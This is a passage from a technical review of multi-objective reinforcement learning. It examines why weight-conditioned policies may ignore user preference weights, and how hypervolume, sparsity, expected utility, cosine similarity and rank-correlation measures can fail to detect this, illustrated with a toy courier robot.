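In 2025, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a single policy network may be unable to give each set of weights its own solution. They use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It receives the weights w and produces parameters φ(w) for a policy. Because training was unstable, they blend these with a second set of parameters θ₁ that does not depend on the weights:

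θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αφ(w).

The number α, fixed for each task, sets the hypernetwork's share. The policy is again trained for a high scalarised return averaged over random weights, and the tested versions also use PD-MORL's cosine and angle terms.

Liu and colleagues argue theoretically that the hypernetwork design has a higher Rademacher complexity than PD-MORL's network, which roughly means it can fit random patterns better. It could therefore represent more varied policies, but training won't necessarily produce them. If φ(w) comes out the same for all weights, the policy ignores the weights. When Liu and colleagues removed θ₁ and used only the hypernetwork, hypervolume, which measures how much of the objective space the solutions dominate, fell on all five simulated robots.

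Liu and colleagues also report that envelope Q-learning and PD-MORL found only one policy in two versions of a task called Fruit Tree Navigation, which would mean that both ignored their weights completely. This is doubtful because all three methods have exactly the same hypervolume in the smaller version, 6920.58, and a single solution is unlikely to match a whole set so precisely. The claim seems to be based on blank entries for sparsity, a measure of the gaps between solutions. Liu and colleagues leave sparsity blank when a method finds only one solution, but Basaklar and colleagues had left it blank because they considered the gaps in this task to be the same for both methods.

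### What ignoring the weights costs

How strongly the average scalarised return pushes a policy to respond depends on how much it loses by not responding. A policy that ignores the weights has the same return vector v at every setting. Its average score is therefore

E[w·v] = E[w]·v,

where E is the average over weights. If the weights are drawn uniformly, E[w] is the vector of equal weights, so the best policy of this kind is the one that is optimal at equal weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues train such a policy as a baseline by removing the weight inputs from MOPPO's networks.

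For the courier, this policy is B, with an average score of 6. A policy that uses the weights can choose C for speed weights up to 4/9, B between 4/9 and 5/9, and A above 5/9. Averaged over all weights, these ranges contribute 3.56, 0.67 and 3.56, for an average score of 7.78. Ignoring the weights lowers the average score by 1.78, or about 23 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation with the speed returns multiplied by various factors.

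| Speed returns multiplied by | Best behaviour if weights are ignored | Its average score | Best average score using the weights | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 6 | 7.78 | 23% |
| 2 | A | 10.5 | 12.03 | 13% |
| 5 | A | 25.5 | 26.28 | 3% |
| 10 | A | 50.5 | 50.93 | 0.8% |

With a factor of 10, a courier that always drives at full speed gets over 99 per cent of the attainable score. Driving at full speed does much better than the other behaviours at most settings, and the few settings where it is the wrong choice contribute little to the average.

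The same effect appears in individual updates. The fast step from the MOPPO example now has an advantage vector of (4, −0.5). Its weighted sum is 3.55 at weights of (0.9, 0.1) and −0.05 at (0.1, 0.9), so the push towards driving fast at the first weights is about 70 times as strong as the push against it at the second. Returns also vary by chance from run to run, which can easily hide a difference of 0.05.

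The policy loses return only for users whose speed weight is below 1/9, but for them the loss is large. It averages 3.8 out of a possible 10.3, and a user who puts all the weight on battery gets a return of 1 instead of 10.

Ignoring the weights can also be cheap for a harmless reason. If the original courier's steady behaviour returned (9, 9) instead of (6, 6), always choosing it would cost only 1.2 per cent on average, and no user would lose more than 1 point. (The percentages also depend on where zero lies. Adding 10 to both of the original courier's returns at every setting would leave the loss at 1.78 but reduce it from 23 to 10 per cent.)

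To offset differences in scale, Terekhov and Gulcehre use PopArt, which keeps a running estimate of how widely each objective's returns vary. They divide each advantage by this spread before applying the weights, so multiplying all speed rewards by 10 no longer makes a difference. The weights then apply to the rescaled objectives, which is unsuitable if they are meant to set the value of one unit of each original objective. In their test on the ore-cart task, performance was slightly better without this division, a loss they accept in exchange for independence from units. But they measured the quality of the solutions, not the response to the weights, so the test doesn't show whether rescaling makes a policy more responsive.

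De las Heras Molins and colleagues kept the original reward sizes in their games. In one of them, a battle between two teams, destroying a tower earns 4.53 and an experience gain earns 0.0017, a ratio of roughly 2,700. The ratio between total returns may be much smaller, since experience gains may be far more frequent. They suggest reward design, the training process and the structure of the environment as possible reasons for the weak responses they found, but did not test which was responsible. It follows arithmetically that unequal scales can remove the incentive to respond, but how often this happens in trained agents is still an inference.

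### Too little experience with some weights

Even where responding to the weights would improve results, an agent may not see the relevant weights often enough in training to learn to do so. With two objectives, a uniform draw gives speed a weight above 0.9 in one run out of ten. With D objectives, the probability that a particular weight exceeds t is (1 − t)^(D−1). Fruit Tree Navigation has six objectives, so a given objective gets more than half the weight in 1 run out of 32, and more than 0.9 in 1 out of 100,000. The agent therefore gets hardly any training on the weights of a user who cares almost exclusively about one objective.

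In Fruit Tree Navigation, Yang and colleagues varied how many weight vectors the agent applied to each batch of past experience. With more weight vectors, the agent's scalarised return was closer on average to the best attainable, both for envelope Q-learning and for an ordinary version that does not search over other weights. They did not test what happens when a particular region of weights is missing from training.

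Training with the same number of runs for each set of weights can still produce unequal amounts of data. Basaklar and colleagues note that a robot trying to save energy moves slowly and falls less often, so its runs last longer. If slow runs lasted 1,000 steps and fast ones 100, the slow runs would supply 91 per cent of the stored experience. To counter this, their method, PD-MORL, stores each step again under several other randomly drawn weights and assigns parallel processes to different regions of the weight space. The imbalance is a plausible reason for these measures, but its effect on how strongly a policy responds to the weights has not been measured. De las Heras Molins and colleagues had a related problem in the game Snake, where they had to cut episodes short so that the agent would receive new weights regularly.

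At the edge of the simplex, an objective with zero weight drops out of the update. In a task where a submarine trades fuel for treasure, Terekhov and Gulcehre found a few poor solutions near the point where fuel has zero weight, which they attribute to the policy's difficulty in learning there.

### Sparse rewards and lost exploration

An agent can't learn to trade off an objective if it never receives the reward for it. Suppose the courier earns a third reward for reaching a remote depot, but never gets there during training. Once the critic has learned to predict no depot reward, the third number in the advantage vector is always zero. Raising the weight on the depot then makes the other two terms smaller without changing their balance, and at a weight of 1 the update contains no information. The policy may then behave at that setting much as it does at neighbouring ones.

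This is an inference, although Basaklar and colleagues observed something similar in their submarine task. Early in training, their agent ran out of time before it could reach the more valuable treasures, and most of its solutions were stuck in one part of the range, even though parallel processes were collecting experience for different weights. The solutions later spread out, which Basaklar and colleagues attribute to the re-stored experience and the directional term, but these observations don't separate their effects.

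An agent may also stop exploring too early. When Terekhov and Gulcehre gave MOPPO only a very small bonus for random actions on the ore-cart task, training collapsed in all 12 configurations they tried. They describe such collapses as ending in trivial policies with no randomness. Such a policy would probably also ignore its weights, but they did not measure this.

### Averaging over neighbouring weights

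Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This lets a weight-conditioned policy handle weights it wasn't trained on, but it can also make the policy respond less sharply when the weights change. Suppose the courier's network can't distinguish speed weights that differ by less than 0.25. At each setting, it then learns the behavior that scores best on average over all weights within that distance.

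This changes nothing for the original courier. Scalarised returns are linear in the weights, so the behaviour that is best on average over a range is also best at the range's midpoint. Both switches, at 0.44 and 0.56, are far enough from the ends of the weight scale that the midpoint is the requested weight.

When speed returns are multiplied by 10, the robot drives at full speed whatever weight the user sets. A user who asks for a speed weight of 0 gets the behaviour that is best on average for weights between 0 and 0.25. The midpoint of that range is 0.125, and full speed is better above 0.111. Every other setting has a higher midpoint, so full speed is chosen there too. The network would have to distinguish weights more finely to find the narrow range where saving battery is better, but doing so would raise its average score by less than 1 per cent.

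This mechanism is also inferred. Terekhov and Gulcehre compared network designs and found that how the weights enter the network affects solution quality, and that the best design differs between tasks. They did not test how finely each design distinguishes neighbouring weights. An experiment could test this by keeping the environment fixed, changing the units to move the switching points, and recording the returns at closely spaced weights.

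## What hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility leave out

A policy can earn almost the best attainable average return without responding to its weights, so we need a separate test of whether it responds. Most papers rely on scores from the wider field of multi-objective optimisation, mainly hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility. Each is calculated from a set of return vectors and, in its standard form, does not use information about which weights produced which vector.

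*C-MORL* (2024), which compares a stored-set method with weight-conditioned policies, describes how to obtain a set of return vectors from a single policy. With two objectives, the tester runs the policy at 101 evenly spaced weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and records the returns. The tester then drops every return vector that another one dominates and computes hypervolume and sparsity from the rest.

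### Hypervolume

The hypervolume of a set S is

HV(S; r) = volume of the union of the boxes between r and v, for all v in S,

where r is a reference point worse than every solution. With two objectives it is an area. For the courier's A = (10, 1), B = (6, 6) and C = (1, 10), with r at the origin, the region is 10 high for speeds from 0 to 1, 6 high from 1 to 6, and 1 high from 6 to 10. The area is 10 + 30 + 4 = 44.

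Hypervolume is popular for good reasons. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains that a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, and that only hypervolume-based scores are known to guarantee this. The true Pareto front has the largest possible hypervolume, but a tester can compare two sets without knowing where that front lies.

Hypervolume is hard to interpret, however, because it doesn't correspond to anything a user values, as Hayes and colleagues point out. In their reservoir example, one training iteration almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30 per cent. Hypervolume can also rise when users gain nothing. If the courier's steady behaviour returned only (5, 5), adding it to A and C would raise the hypervolume from 19 to 35, although no linear weights would select it.

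Hayes and colleagues warn that one extra solution at the end of the front can raise hypervolume a great deal, while de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe a bias towards the centre. Either can happen, depending on the reference point r. With r at the origin, improving B by one point on both objectives adds 11 to the courier's hypervolume, and improving A by the same amount adds 6. With r at (−20, −20), improving B still adds 11, but improving A adds 26.

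The choice of reference point can change which agent has the higher hypervolume. A better-built courier that ignores its weights and returns (9, 9) at every setting would have a hypervolume of 81 with r at the origin, far above the 44 of the courier that offers A, B and C. With r at (−20, −20), the courier that ignores its weights would score 841 and the other 844, reversing the order. Both reference points meet the usual requirement, stated in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026), that every point of the true front dominates the reference point.

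Rescaling alone does not change the ranking of agents. If a tester multiplies all speed returns by 10 and moves the reference point to match, every hypervolume grows tenfold. But testers often tie the reference point to the data. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescale returns by the lowest and highest values across all the agents compared, and place the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values. Adding a third agent can then change the ranking of the other two. Suppose a tester scales the returns of all agents to run from 0 to 1 and sets r at (−0.1, −0.1). The (9, 9) courier has a much larger hypervolume than the A, B, C courier. If the tester adds a courier that returns (−20, −20), the reference point moves to (−23, −23) in the original units, and the A, B, C courier has the larger hypervolume, by just under 1 per cent.

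### Sparsity

Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions. The tester sorts the n solutions separately on each objective, squares the gaps between neighbouring values, and computes

SP(S) = (sum of all squared gaps on all objectives) / (n − 1).

The courier's speed returns of 10, 6 and 1 have gaps of 4 and 5, and so do its battery returns. Its sparsity is (16 + 25 + 16 + 25)/2 = 41.

Papers treat lower sparsity as better because closely spaced solutions let a user choose a trade-off more precisely. Basaklar and colleagues report sparsity because they consider hypervolume insufficient by itself. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a more recent training method, is still evaluated on hypervolume and sparsity.

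Sparsity doesn't distinguish a front with many solutions from one that is merely short. Hayes and colleagues argue that if two sets have equal hypervolume, users should prefer the one whose solutions lie further apart because it gives them more choice. A few lines later they introduce sparsity, which usually favours the set whose solutions are closer together if both have the same number of solutions. In its text, *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) treats low sparsity as a sign that solutions are well dispersed, but in a figure caption it treats high sparsity as a sign that they are evenly spread.

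For a weight-conditioned policy this is a serious defect, because a policy that responds strongly spreads its returns widely. A policy that doesn't respond at all has only one solution, for which the sparsity formula divides by zero. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from preference feedback, warns that a front collapsed to a single solution can get a low sparsity value that looks favourable, and recommends reading sparsity alongside hypervolume.

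That precaution isn't always enough. Suppose a courier returns (7.2, 6.8) at weights of (0.9, 0.1), (7, 7) at equal weights and (6.8, 7.2) at (0.1, 0.9). It hardly responds to the weights, yet its hypervolume is 51.7 and its sparsity 0.08, so it beats the A, B, C courier on both scores. But its scalarised return under the users' own weights averages only 7.11 over the three settings, compared with 8.07 for a courier that delivers A, B and C as requested.

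### Expected utility

Expected utility comes closer to what users want. For linear weights, its usual definition is

EU(S) = E[max over v in S of w·v].

For each set of weights, the tester finds the solution in the set with the highest scalarised return, and then averages these returns. At the three settings used above, the courier's best values are 9.1, 6 and 9.1, so its expected utility is 8.07. (The figure of 7.78 for the same courier averages over all possible weights.)

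Hayes and colleagues prefer expected utility to hypervolume because it measures how well a set of policies serves its users, but the tester has to decide how likely each set of weights is. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) rejects expected utility partly because no feedback from real users was available. Others treat all weights as equally likely.

The maximum in the formula suits a stored set of policies from which a program picks the best one. A weight-conditioned policy involves no such choice, so De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that the score can overstate the utility the policy will achieve.

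### Swapping the outcomes

Suppose a policy returns v(w) at each setting w. If the same return vectors were assigned to different settings, the set S of return vectors would not change, so any score computed from S alone, including hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, would stay the same. For example, three different return vectors can be assigned to three settings in six ways, and all six get the same scores.

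The table compares a courier that follows its weights, one that does the reverse, and the one that always returns (9, 9). The last column gives the average of w·v(w), the scalarised return the user receives.

| Courier | Returns at (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.9) | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Utility received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | (10, 1), (6, 6), (1, 10) | 44 | 41 | 8.07 | 8.07 |
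| Reversed | (1, 10), (6, 6), (10, 1) | 44 | 41 | 8.07 | 3.27 |
| Unresponsive | (9, 9), (9, 9), (9, 9) | 81 | undefined | 9 | 9 |

The obedient and reversed couriers have the same hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, even though the reversed courier's users receive less than half as much. The unresponsive courier has the best hypervolume and expected utility of the three, and its sparsity is undefined.

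A different score of the same type would not help. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) studies scores that take the best scalarised value in a set and average it over many ways of scalarising. Expected utility has this form by definition, and the paper shows that hypervolume does too. In two dimensions, hypervolume is π/4 times the squared distance from the reference point to the edge of the dominated region, averaged over all directions. Two other common scores, which measure the distance from a set of ideal points, also have this form after a small transformation. All of these scores use the best member of the set for each scalarisation, regardless of which weights produced it.

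Discarding the dominated outcomes also hides failures. Suppose a courier returns A at weights (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0, 1), but gets stuck at the other 98 of the 101 settings and returns the outcome (1, 1). Its hypervolume is still 44 and its expected utility is still 7.80, as if it had worked throughout, but its users receive an average utility of 1.23. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that hypervolume doesn't show how reliable a single attempt is. They also report the proportion of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. This would be only 3 per cent for the stuck courier, but it is 100 per cent for the reversed courier and for one that always returns exactly the same vector.

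Chance variation can also make a policy appear to offer a choice between trade-offs. If a courier whose behavior doesn't depend on its weights averages (6, 6), one batch of test runs might average (6.3, 5.8) and another (5.8, 6.3). Neither result dominates the other, so a tester who keeps both gets a hypervolume of 39.4 instead of 36.

Hypervolume and expected utility do measure what a policy could deliver if someone found the right input for every request. For example, an engineer who knows that a courier is reversed can put a lookup table in front of it, so that a request for (0.9, 0.1) reaches the policy as (0.1, 0.9) and users receive the full 8.07. However, building the table requires accurate measurements of the returns at many settings, and a table cannot add behaviours to a policy that has only one.

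### Averaging the utility received

The obvious repair is to drop the maximum and average what the user receives,

E[w·v(w)].

Some papers already report this measure as "expected utility". *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines the term in exactly this way. *C-MORL* uses the best member of the set for stored policies, but for weight-conditioned policies it uses the results of running the policy at each weight setting. A reader comparing figures from two papers therefore has to check which definition each one uses.

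*Bone Soups* (2025), which merges language models to balance several objectives, similarly redefines sparsity to compare the outcomes of consecutive weight vectors. This version would detect a courier whose outcomes were shuffled, but not one whose outcomes were in exactly reverse order.

Averaging the utility received does catch the reversed courier, which falls from 8.07 to 3.27. It still ranks the unresponsive courier first, with 9. The reason becomes clear when the average is split in two:

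E[w·v(w)] = E[w]·E[v(w)] + Σⱼ Cov(wⱼ, vⱼ),

where Cov(wⱼ, vⱼ) is the covariance between the weight on objective j and the return on it, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The first term is what users would receive on average if the policy's outcomes were assigned to the settings at random. It reflects general skill. The second term is what they gain or lose because of how the outcomes are assigned.

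| Courier | Skill | Response | Utility received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 5.67 | +2.40 | 8.07 |
| Reversed | 5.67 | −2.40 | 3.27 |
| Unresponsive | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |

The response term is half the average, over all pairs of settings, of the product (w′ − w)·(v′ − v) from the law of supply, so it is never negative for an optimal policy. The total alone can't distinguish a skilful policy that ignores its weights from a less skilful one that uses them well. Reporting both terms does, but the response term still depends on units, and an objective with large returns can dominate it.

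Averaging can also hide a serious failure that affects few users, as with the courier that always drives at full speed because its speed returns are ten times larger. Hayes and colleagues describe a worst-case score, maximal utility loss, which is the most any user loses by choosing from the set rather than from all optimal solutions. This score also assumes that someone picks the best member of the set, so the reversed courier would lose nothing. If the tester instead uses the outcome each user actually receives, the reversed courier loses 7.2 at both outer settings. This version requires the best attainable return at each setting, which testers seldom know. For the original score, Hayes and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal solutions with the pooled solutions of all the algorithms compared, and that would work here too.

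### When an unresponsive policy earns more

Responding to the weights may not matter if users receive more from a policy that doesn't. The unresponsive courier returns 9 at equal weights, compared with 6 for the responsive one, and is only 0.1 behind at the outer settings. If it returned (9.2, 9.2), it would be ahead at all three. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found something similar in two of their three games, where an agent that ignored the weights had the highest expected utility. If the weights are prices, the scalarised return is the user's income, and it would be foolish to accept less income just to have a courier that visibly responds.

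The usual reply is that a control also has to work when needs change. At weights of (1, 0), the obedient courier earns 10 and the (9.2, 9.2) courier earns 9.2. The obedient courier does better whenever either weight exceeds about 0.91, which is just outside the range that the three settings cover. Some needs also aren't weighted sums. For example, if the robot needs a battery return of at least 9.5 to get back to its base, the obedient courier can achieve that with behaviour C, but the other courier can't at any weights.

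This reply has a limit, though. To earn at least as much as the obedient courier at *every* setting, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), an unresponsive policy would have to return at least (10, 10). It would then be at least as good as A, B and C on both objectives, and would meet any minimum requirement that they meet. For the same reason, the badly trained courier that returns (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) scores lower than a robot that always runs behaviour B. The courier's response term is +1.07, but its skill term is only 3, compared with 6 for B.

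An operator might still want the responsive robot if the objectives leave something out. Someone who lowers the weight on speed because the robot is frightening pedestrians wants it to slow down, and a high battery return doesn't make up for its failing to do so. The operator is then using the weights to steer the robot's behaviour, so it matters that the behaviour changes even if the scalarised return falls.

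Responding to the weights does not have to lower the weighted return. A weight-conditioned policy can always copy a policy that ignores the weights by acting the same way at every setting, so an optimal weight-conditioned policy never has a lower weighted return at any weights. If an agent that ignores the weights gets a higher weighted return, the weight-conditioned agent has not been trained well enough.

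## Measures of whether outcomes follow the weights, and their limits

Unlike hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, measures of controllability depend on which weights produced which outcome. Some compare the direction of the return vector with the direction of the weights, and others check whether an objective's return rises with its weight. Both kinds detect a policy that does the reverse of what its user asks, but both can also rank an optimal policy below one that hardly responds to the weights.

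### One score per objective

De las Heras Molins and colleagues treat a policy as a mapping from a weight vector w to the return vector v(w) that it produces. For each objective d, the tester picks a function f^d that grades a weight vector together with the returns it led to. Controllability with respect to that objective is the average grade,

CO^d = E[f^d(w, v(w))],

over weights drawn from the simplex. Adding up CO^d over all objectives gives a total.

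The definition leaves f^d open. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use rank correlation for it, which fits only loosely, because f^d as written takes one pair of weight and return at a time, while rank correlation compares each pair with the others. Suppose a courier has a speed return of 6 at a speed weight of 0.1. That return is in the right order if the courier returns 10 at a weight of 0.9, and in the wrong order if it returns 1 there. The definition works if f^d may also depend on the policy's returns at other weights, which is presumably the intention.

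One measure does fit the template as written. With D objectives, take

f^d(w, v) = (w_d − 1/D) × v_d.

A uniform draw gives each objective an average weight of 1/D, so the average of this product is the covariance between the weight and the return. The sum of these covariances over objectives is the response term from the split of utility into skill and response. At the weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), the obedient courier scores +1.2 on both speed and battery, the reversed courier −1.2 on both, and the unresponsive courier 0 on both. Each score is in the units of its objective's return, so a tester can't use these scores to compare the response on speed with the response on battery. Rank correlation has no units, so it allows that comparison.

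Averaging over the whole simplex can also underrepresent weights that strongly favor one objective. With six objectives, a tester who draws 30 weight vectors uniformly can expect fewer than one to give a particular objective more than half the weight, so the average contains almost no information about how the policy behaves when a user cares mainly about that objective.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity between weights and returns is

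cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|),

where |v| is the length of the vector v. It is the quantity that Basaklar and colleagues build into the training of PD-MORL, although their main comparisons with other methods use hypervolume and sparsity. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, report significantly better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, both papers use cosine similarity to measure controllability.

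The measure averages 1.00 over the three settings for the obedient courier, 0.85 for the one that always returns (9, 9), and 0.47 for the reversed one. This order is correct, but the values are hard to interpret on their own because no fixed value means "no response". Two couriers that both ignore the weights completely get different scores: 0.85 for one that always runs the steady behaviour B = (6, 6), and 0.66 for one that always runs the fast behaviour A = (10, 1).

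De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that cosine similarity doesn't capture the sign of a misalignment. At equal weights, the returns (10, 1) and (1, 10) both score 0.77, although one is too high on speed and the other too high on battery. Cosine similarity also gives one number for all objectives, so a tester can't see which of them the policy neglects.

A bigger difficulty is that an optimal policy's return vector need not point the same way as its weights. Averaged over all weights, the optimal courier scores 0.97. A courier that returned five times its weights, such as (4.5, 0.5) at (0.9, 0.1), would score a perfect 1, even though behaviour B beats that courier on both objectives at every setting. The length of the return vector cancels out of the formula, so a policy can be arbitrarily bad and still score 1.

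The mean cosine also depends on the units used for each objective. If an engineer records speed in units a tenth of the size, the optimal courier returns (100, 1) at the first two settings and (60, 6) at the third, for a mean cosine of 0.64. A courier that always returns (60, 6) scores 0.66, so a policy that ignores the weights now scores higher than the optimal one.

To handle differences in units, de las Heras Molins and colleagues rescale the returns as they do for hypervolume, so the score again depends on which agents they compare. When the comparison includes only the courier's usual outcomes, the obedient courier scores 1.00 after rescaling and the reversed one scores 0.41. If the tester adds a very poor courier that returns (−20, −20), the obedient courier's score drops to 0.92 and the reversed one's rises to 0.77, although neither courier's behavior has changed.

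Whether this counts against the measure depends on what the weights mean. Yang, Zhou and colleagues want to steer an agent's behaviour into a "preference region" of the Pareto front. If a user who sets (0.7, 0.3) is asking for returns in a ratio of 7 to 3, the angle between the two vectors is the right measure. If the weights instead set how much a unit of each objective is worth, it isn't, because an optimal policy may produce returns in a different ratio. A method that trains on the angle, as PD-MORL does, also has an advantage over other methods on a test that uses the angle.

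For language models, *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the mean squared error between the reward vector and the weight vector. Unlike the cosine, this error depends on the size of the rewards, so the rewards have to be on the same scale as the weights. It can also count good results as errors. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), rewards of (1, 1) have an error of 0.25, while rewards of (0.5, 0.5) have none. Rescaling the rewards to sum to one removes this difference.

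### Rank correlation

De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend looking only at order. The tester runs the policy at n settings, ranks the settings by the weight on objective d, and ranks them again by the return on that objective. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks,

ρ^d = cov(R(W^d), R(V^d)) / (σ_R(W^d) × σ_R(V^d)),

where R stands for the ranks, W^d for the weights on objective d, V^d for the returns, and σ for a standard deviation. Without ties, this equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a setting's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with its weight, −1 that it always falls, and values near 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

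Kendall's coefficient τ starts from pairs of settings. A pair is concordant if the setting with the higher weight also has the higher return, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Both coefficients are 1 for the obedient courier and −1 for the reversed one, on both speed and battery. For the courier that always returns (9, 9), the standard deviation of the ranks is zero, so Spearman's coefficient is undefined.

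Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ differ in how heavily they penalize a single large misplacement. Suppose two couriers are tested at five increasing speed weights. The first has speed returns of 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it is fastest at the lowest weight. The second has returns of 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4. Each has four discordant pairs out of ten, so τ is 0.2 for both. But ρ is 0 for the first courier and 0.5 for the second, because ρ squares rank differences, and a setting four places out therefore counts 16 times as much as a setting one place out.

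De las Heras Molins and colleagues advise using Kendall's coefficient when a tester assumes only that returns rise with their weights, and Spearman's when the tester also expects "some proportionality". The advice about Spearman's is doubtful because that coefficient measures differences between ranks, not between returns. Speed returns of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 10 at five evenly spaced weights give ρ = 1, as would any other rising sequence. The ordinary correlation between the weights and these returns is 0.73, which reflects the uneven spacing. There is little reason to demand proportionality anyway, since an optimal policy often responds in steps.

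#### Weak responses with perfect scores

Because ranks contain no information about size, a courier whose speed return moves only from 5.98 to 6.02 over the whole range of weights can have ρ = 1, even though no user would notice the difference. De las Heras Molins and colleagues say that rank correlation satisfies both of their conditions for a controllable policy, including the one that different weights should produce measurably different returns. But what is measurable depends on how many runs the tester averages, and with enough runs a tester can detect any response, however small. If the speed return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 2,048 runs, the number they used for Tetris, has a standard error of 0.02.

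With too few settings, chance alone can produce a high ρ. If a courier's behaviour doesn't depend on its weights but its measured returns vary a little, its results at three settings fall in perfect order one time in six. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use 30 settings, at which ρ for such a courier has a standard deviation of about 0.19. They mark a value as significant when the probability of getting one at least as far from zero by chance is below 0.001, which requires a ρ of about 0.57 in either direction. Passing this test is evidence that the courier responds to its weights, but it doesn't show that the response is large enough to be useful.

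A courier's returns can follow the order of the weights even when it performs poorly on every objective. The badly trained courier that returns (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) has ρ = 1 on both objectives, the same as the obedient courier.

#### Optimal policies with low scores

An optimal policy that responds in steps has many tied returns, and ties lower both coefficients. At 101 evenly spaced settings, the optimal courier has a speed return of 1 at 45 of them, 6 at 11 and 10 at the other 45. This gives a ρ of 0.91 and a Kendall's coefficient of 0.77, even in the version that corrects for ties (τ-b). If small random variations break the ties, ρ averages 0.82.

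Rank correlation depends on the units of the rewards because they determine where an optimal policy switches, even though rescaling a given set of returns doesn't change their ranks. With speed returns ten times larger, the optimal courier drives at full speed at 89 of the 101 settings, and its ρ on speed falls to 0.56, or about 0.32 if chance variations break the ties. The courier that moves from 5.98 to 6.02 in small, even steps still scores 1.

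With three or more objectives, changes in the other weights can also lower the score, because an optimal policy may deliver less speed even when the speed weight rises. In the earlier example with two behaviours, P = (1, 0, 2) and Q = (0, 2, 0), an optimal policy tested on weights drawn uniformly from the simplex has the following values of ρ.

| Objective | ρ of an optimal policy | Highest possible ρ with the same ties |
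|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Battery | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Punctuality | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Ties alone would lower each value to 0.82. Most of the remaining drop on speed occurs because punctuality and battery largely determine which behaviour is best. A tester who saw 0.32 for speed and 0.81 for battery might conclude that training had failed on speed, even though no policy could serve these users better.

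#### Undefined values and averages

When the weights or the returns barely vary, de las Heras Molins and colleagues leave the coefficient out. The omission is arithmetically correct, but it removes the result for exactly the objective that the policy ignores. If someone then averages the remaining coefficients, a policy's average can rise because the policy doesn't respond to its worst objective at all.

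Averaging across objectives can also hide a reversed response. A policy with coefficients of 1, 1 and −1 on three objectives does the opposite of what its user asks on the third, but its mean of 0.33 is the same as that of a policy that responds weakly on all three, with 0.33 on each. The total in the formal definition of controllability hides this difference too. De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore report each objective separately, and criticise earlier work for publishing only aggregates.

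Reporting a separate coefficient for each objective adds less when there are only two objectives. If no outcome dominates another and there are no ties, the order of the battery returns is the reverse of the order of the speed returns. The weights are reversed in the same way, so the two coefficients are equal.

### The ordering score

Jiang and colleagues include a version of rank correlation in GraphAllocBench, their set of resource-allocation problems. Instead of scattering weight vectors over the simplex, the tester raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps and fills in the other weights at random. The policy runs at each step, which gives a sequence J of returns on that objective. The score for the sweep is

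s = ½(ρ(J, sorted J) + 1),

where "sorted J" is the same sequence in rising order. The tester repeats this for several sweeps and every objective, and the average is the ordering score.

The rescaling makes the scores look higher than the underlying correlations. A sequence in the right order scores 1 and one in reverse order scores 0, so 0.5 means no association and 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5.

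Jiang and colleagues describe the score as a correlation between a weight and its objective, but the formula compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves. When all the returns in a sweep differ, the two calculations give the same result. When some are equal, the sorted copy contains the same ties, so a stretch of weights with constant returns doesn't lower the score. The optimal courier therefore gets an ordering score of 1, although its ρ over 101 settings was 0.91. This makes the ordering score a better measure than ρ for policies that ought to respond in steps.

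But the algorithm also assigns a score of 1 when all the returns in a sweep are equal, so the courier that always returns (9, 9) has a perfect ordering score. The score therefore fails as a test of controllability in the most basic case, when an agent's outcomes don't respond to the weights at all. One could still defend the rule because a constant sequence contains no step in the wrong direction, and an optimal policy may well be constant over some sweeps.

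The rule also means that a tiny change in return can change the score a lot. Suppose a courier gets a speed return of 6 at ten steps in a row, which gives a score of 1. If the first return were 6.1 instead, a difference too small for any user to notice, the correlation with the sorted copy would be −0.11 and the score would drop to 0.44, which is below the level of chance.

The table applies the measures to the three settings used throughout. The faint courier returns (6.02, 5.98), (6, 6) and (5.98, 6.02).

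| Courier | Mean cosine similarity | Spearman's ρ, each objective | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0.47 | −1 | 0 |
| Unresponsive, always (9, 9) | 0.85 | undefined | 1 |
| Faint | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Badly trained: (5, 1), (3, 3), (1, 5) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Every measure identifies the reversed courier, but none distinguishes the badly trained courier from the obedient one. Only cosine similarity distinguishes the faint courier from the obedient one.

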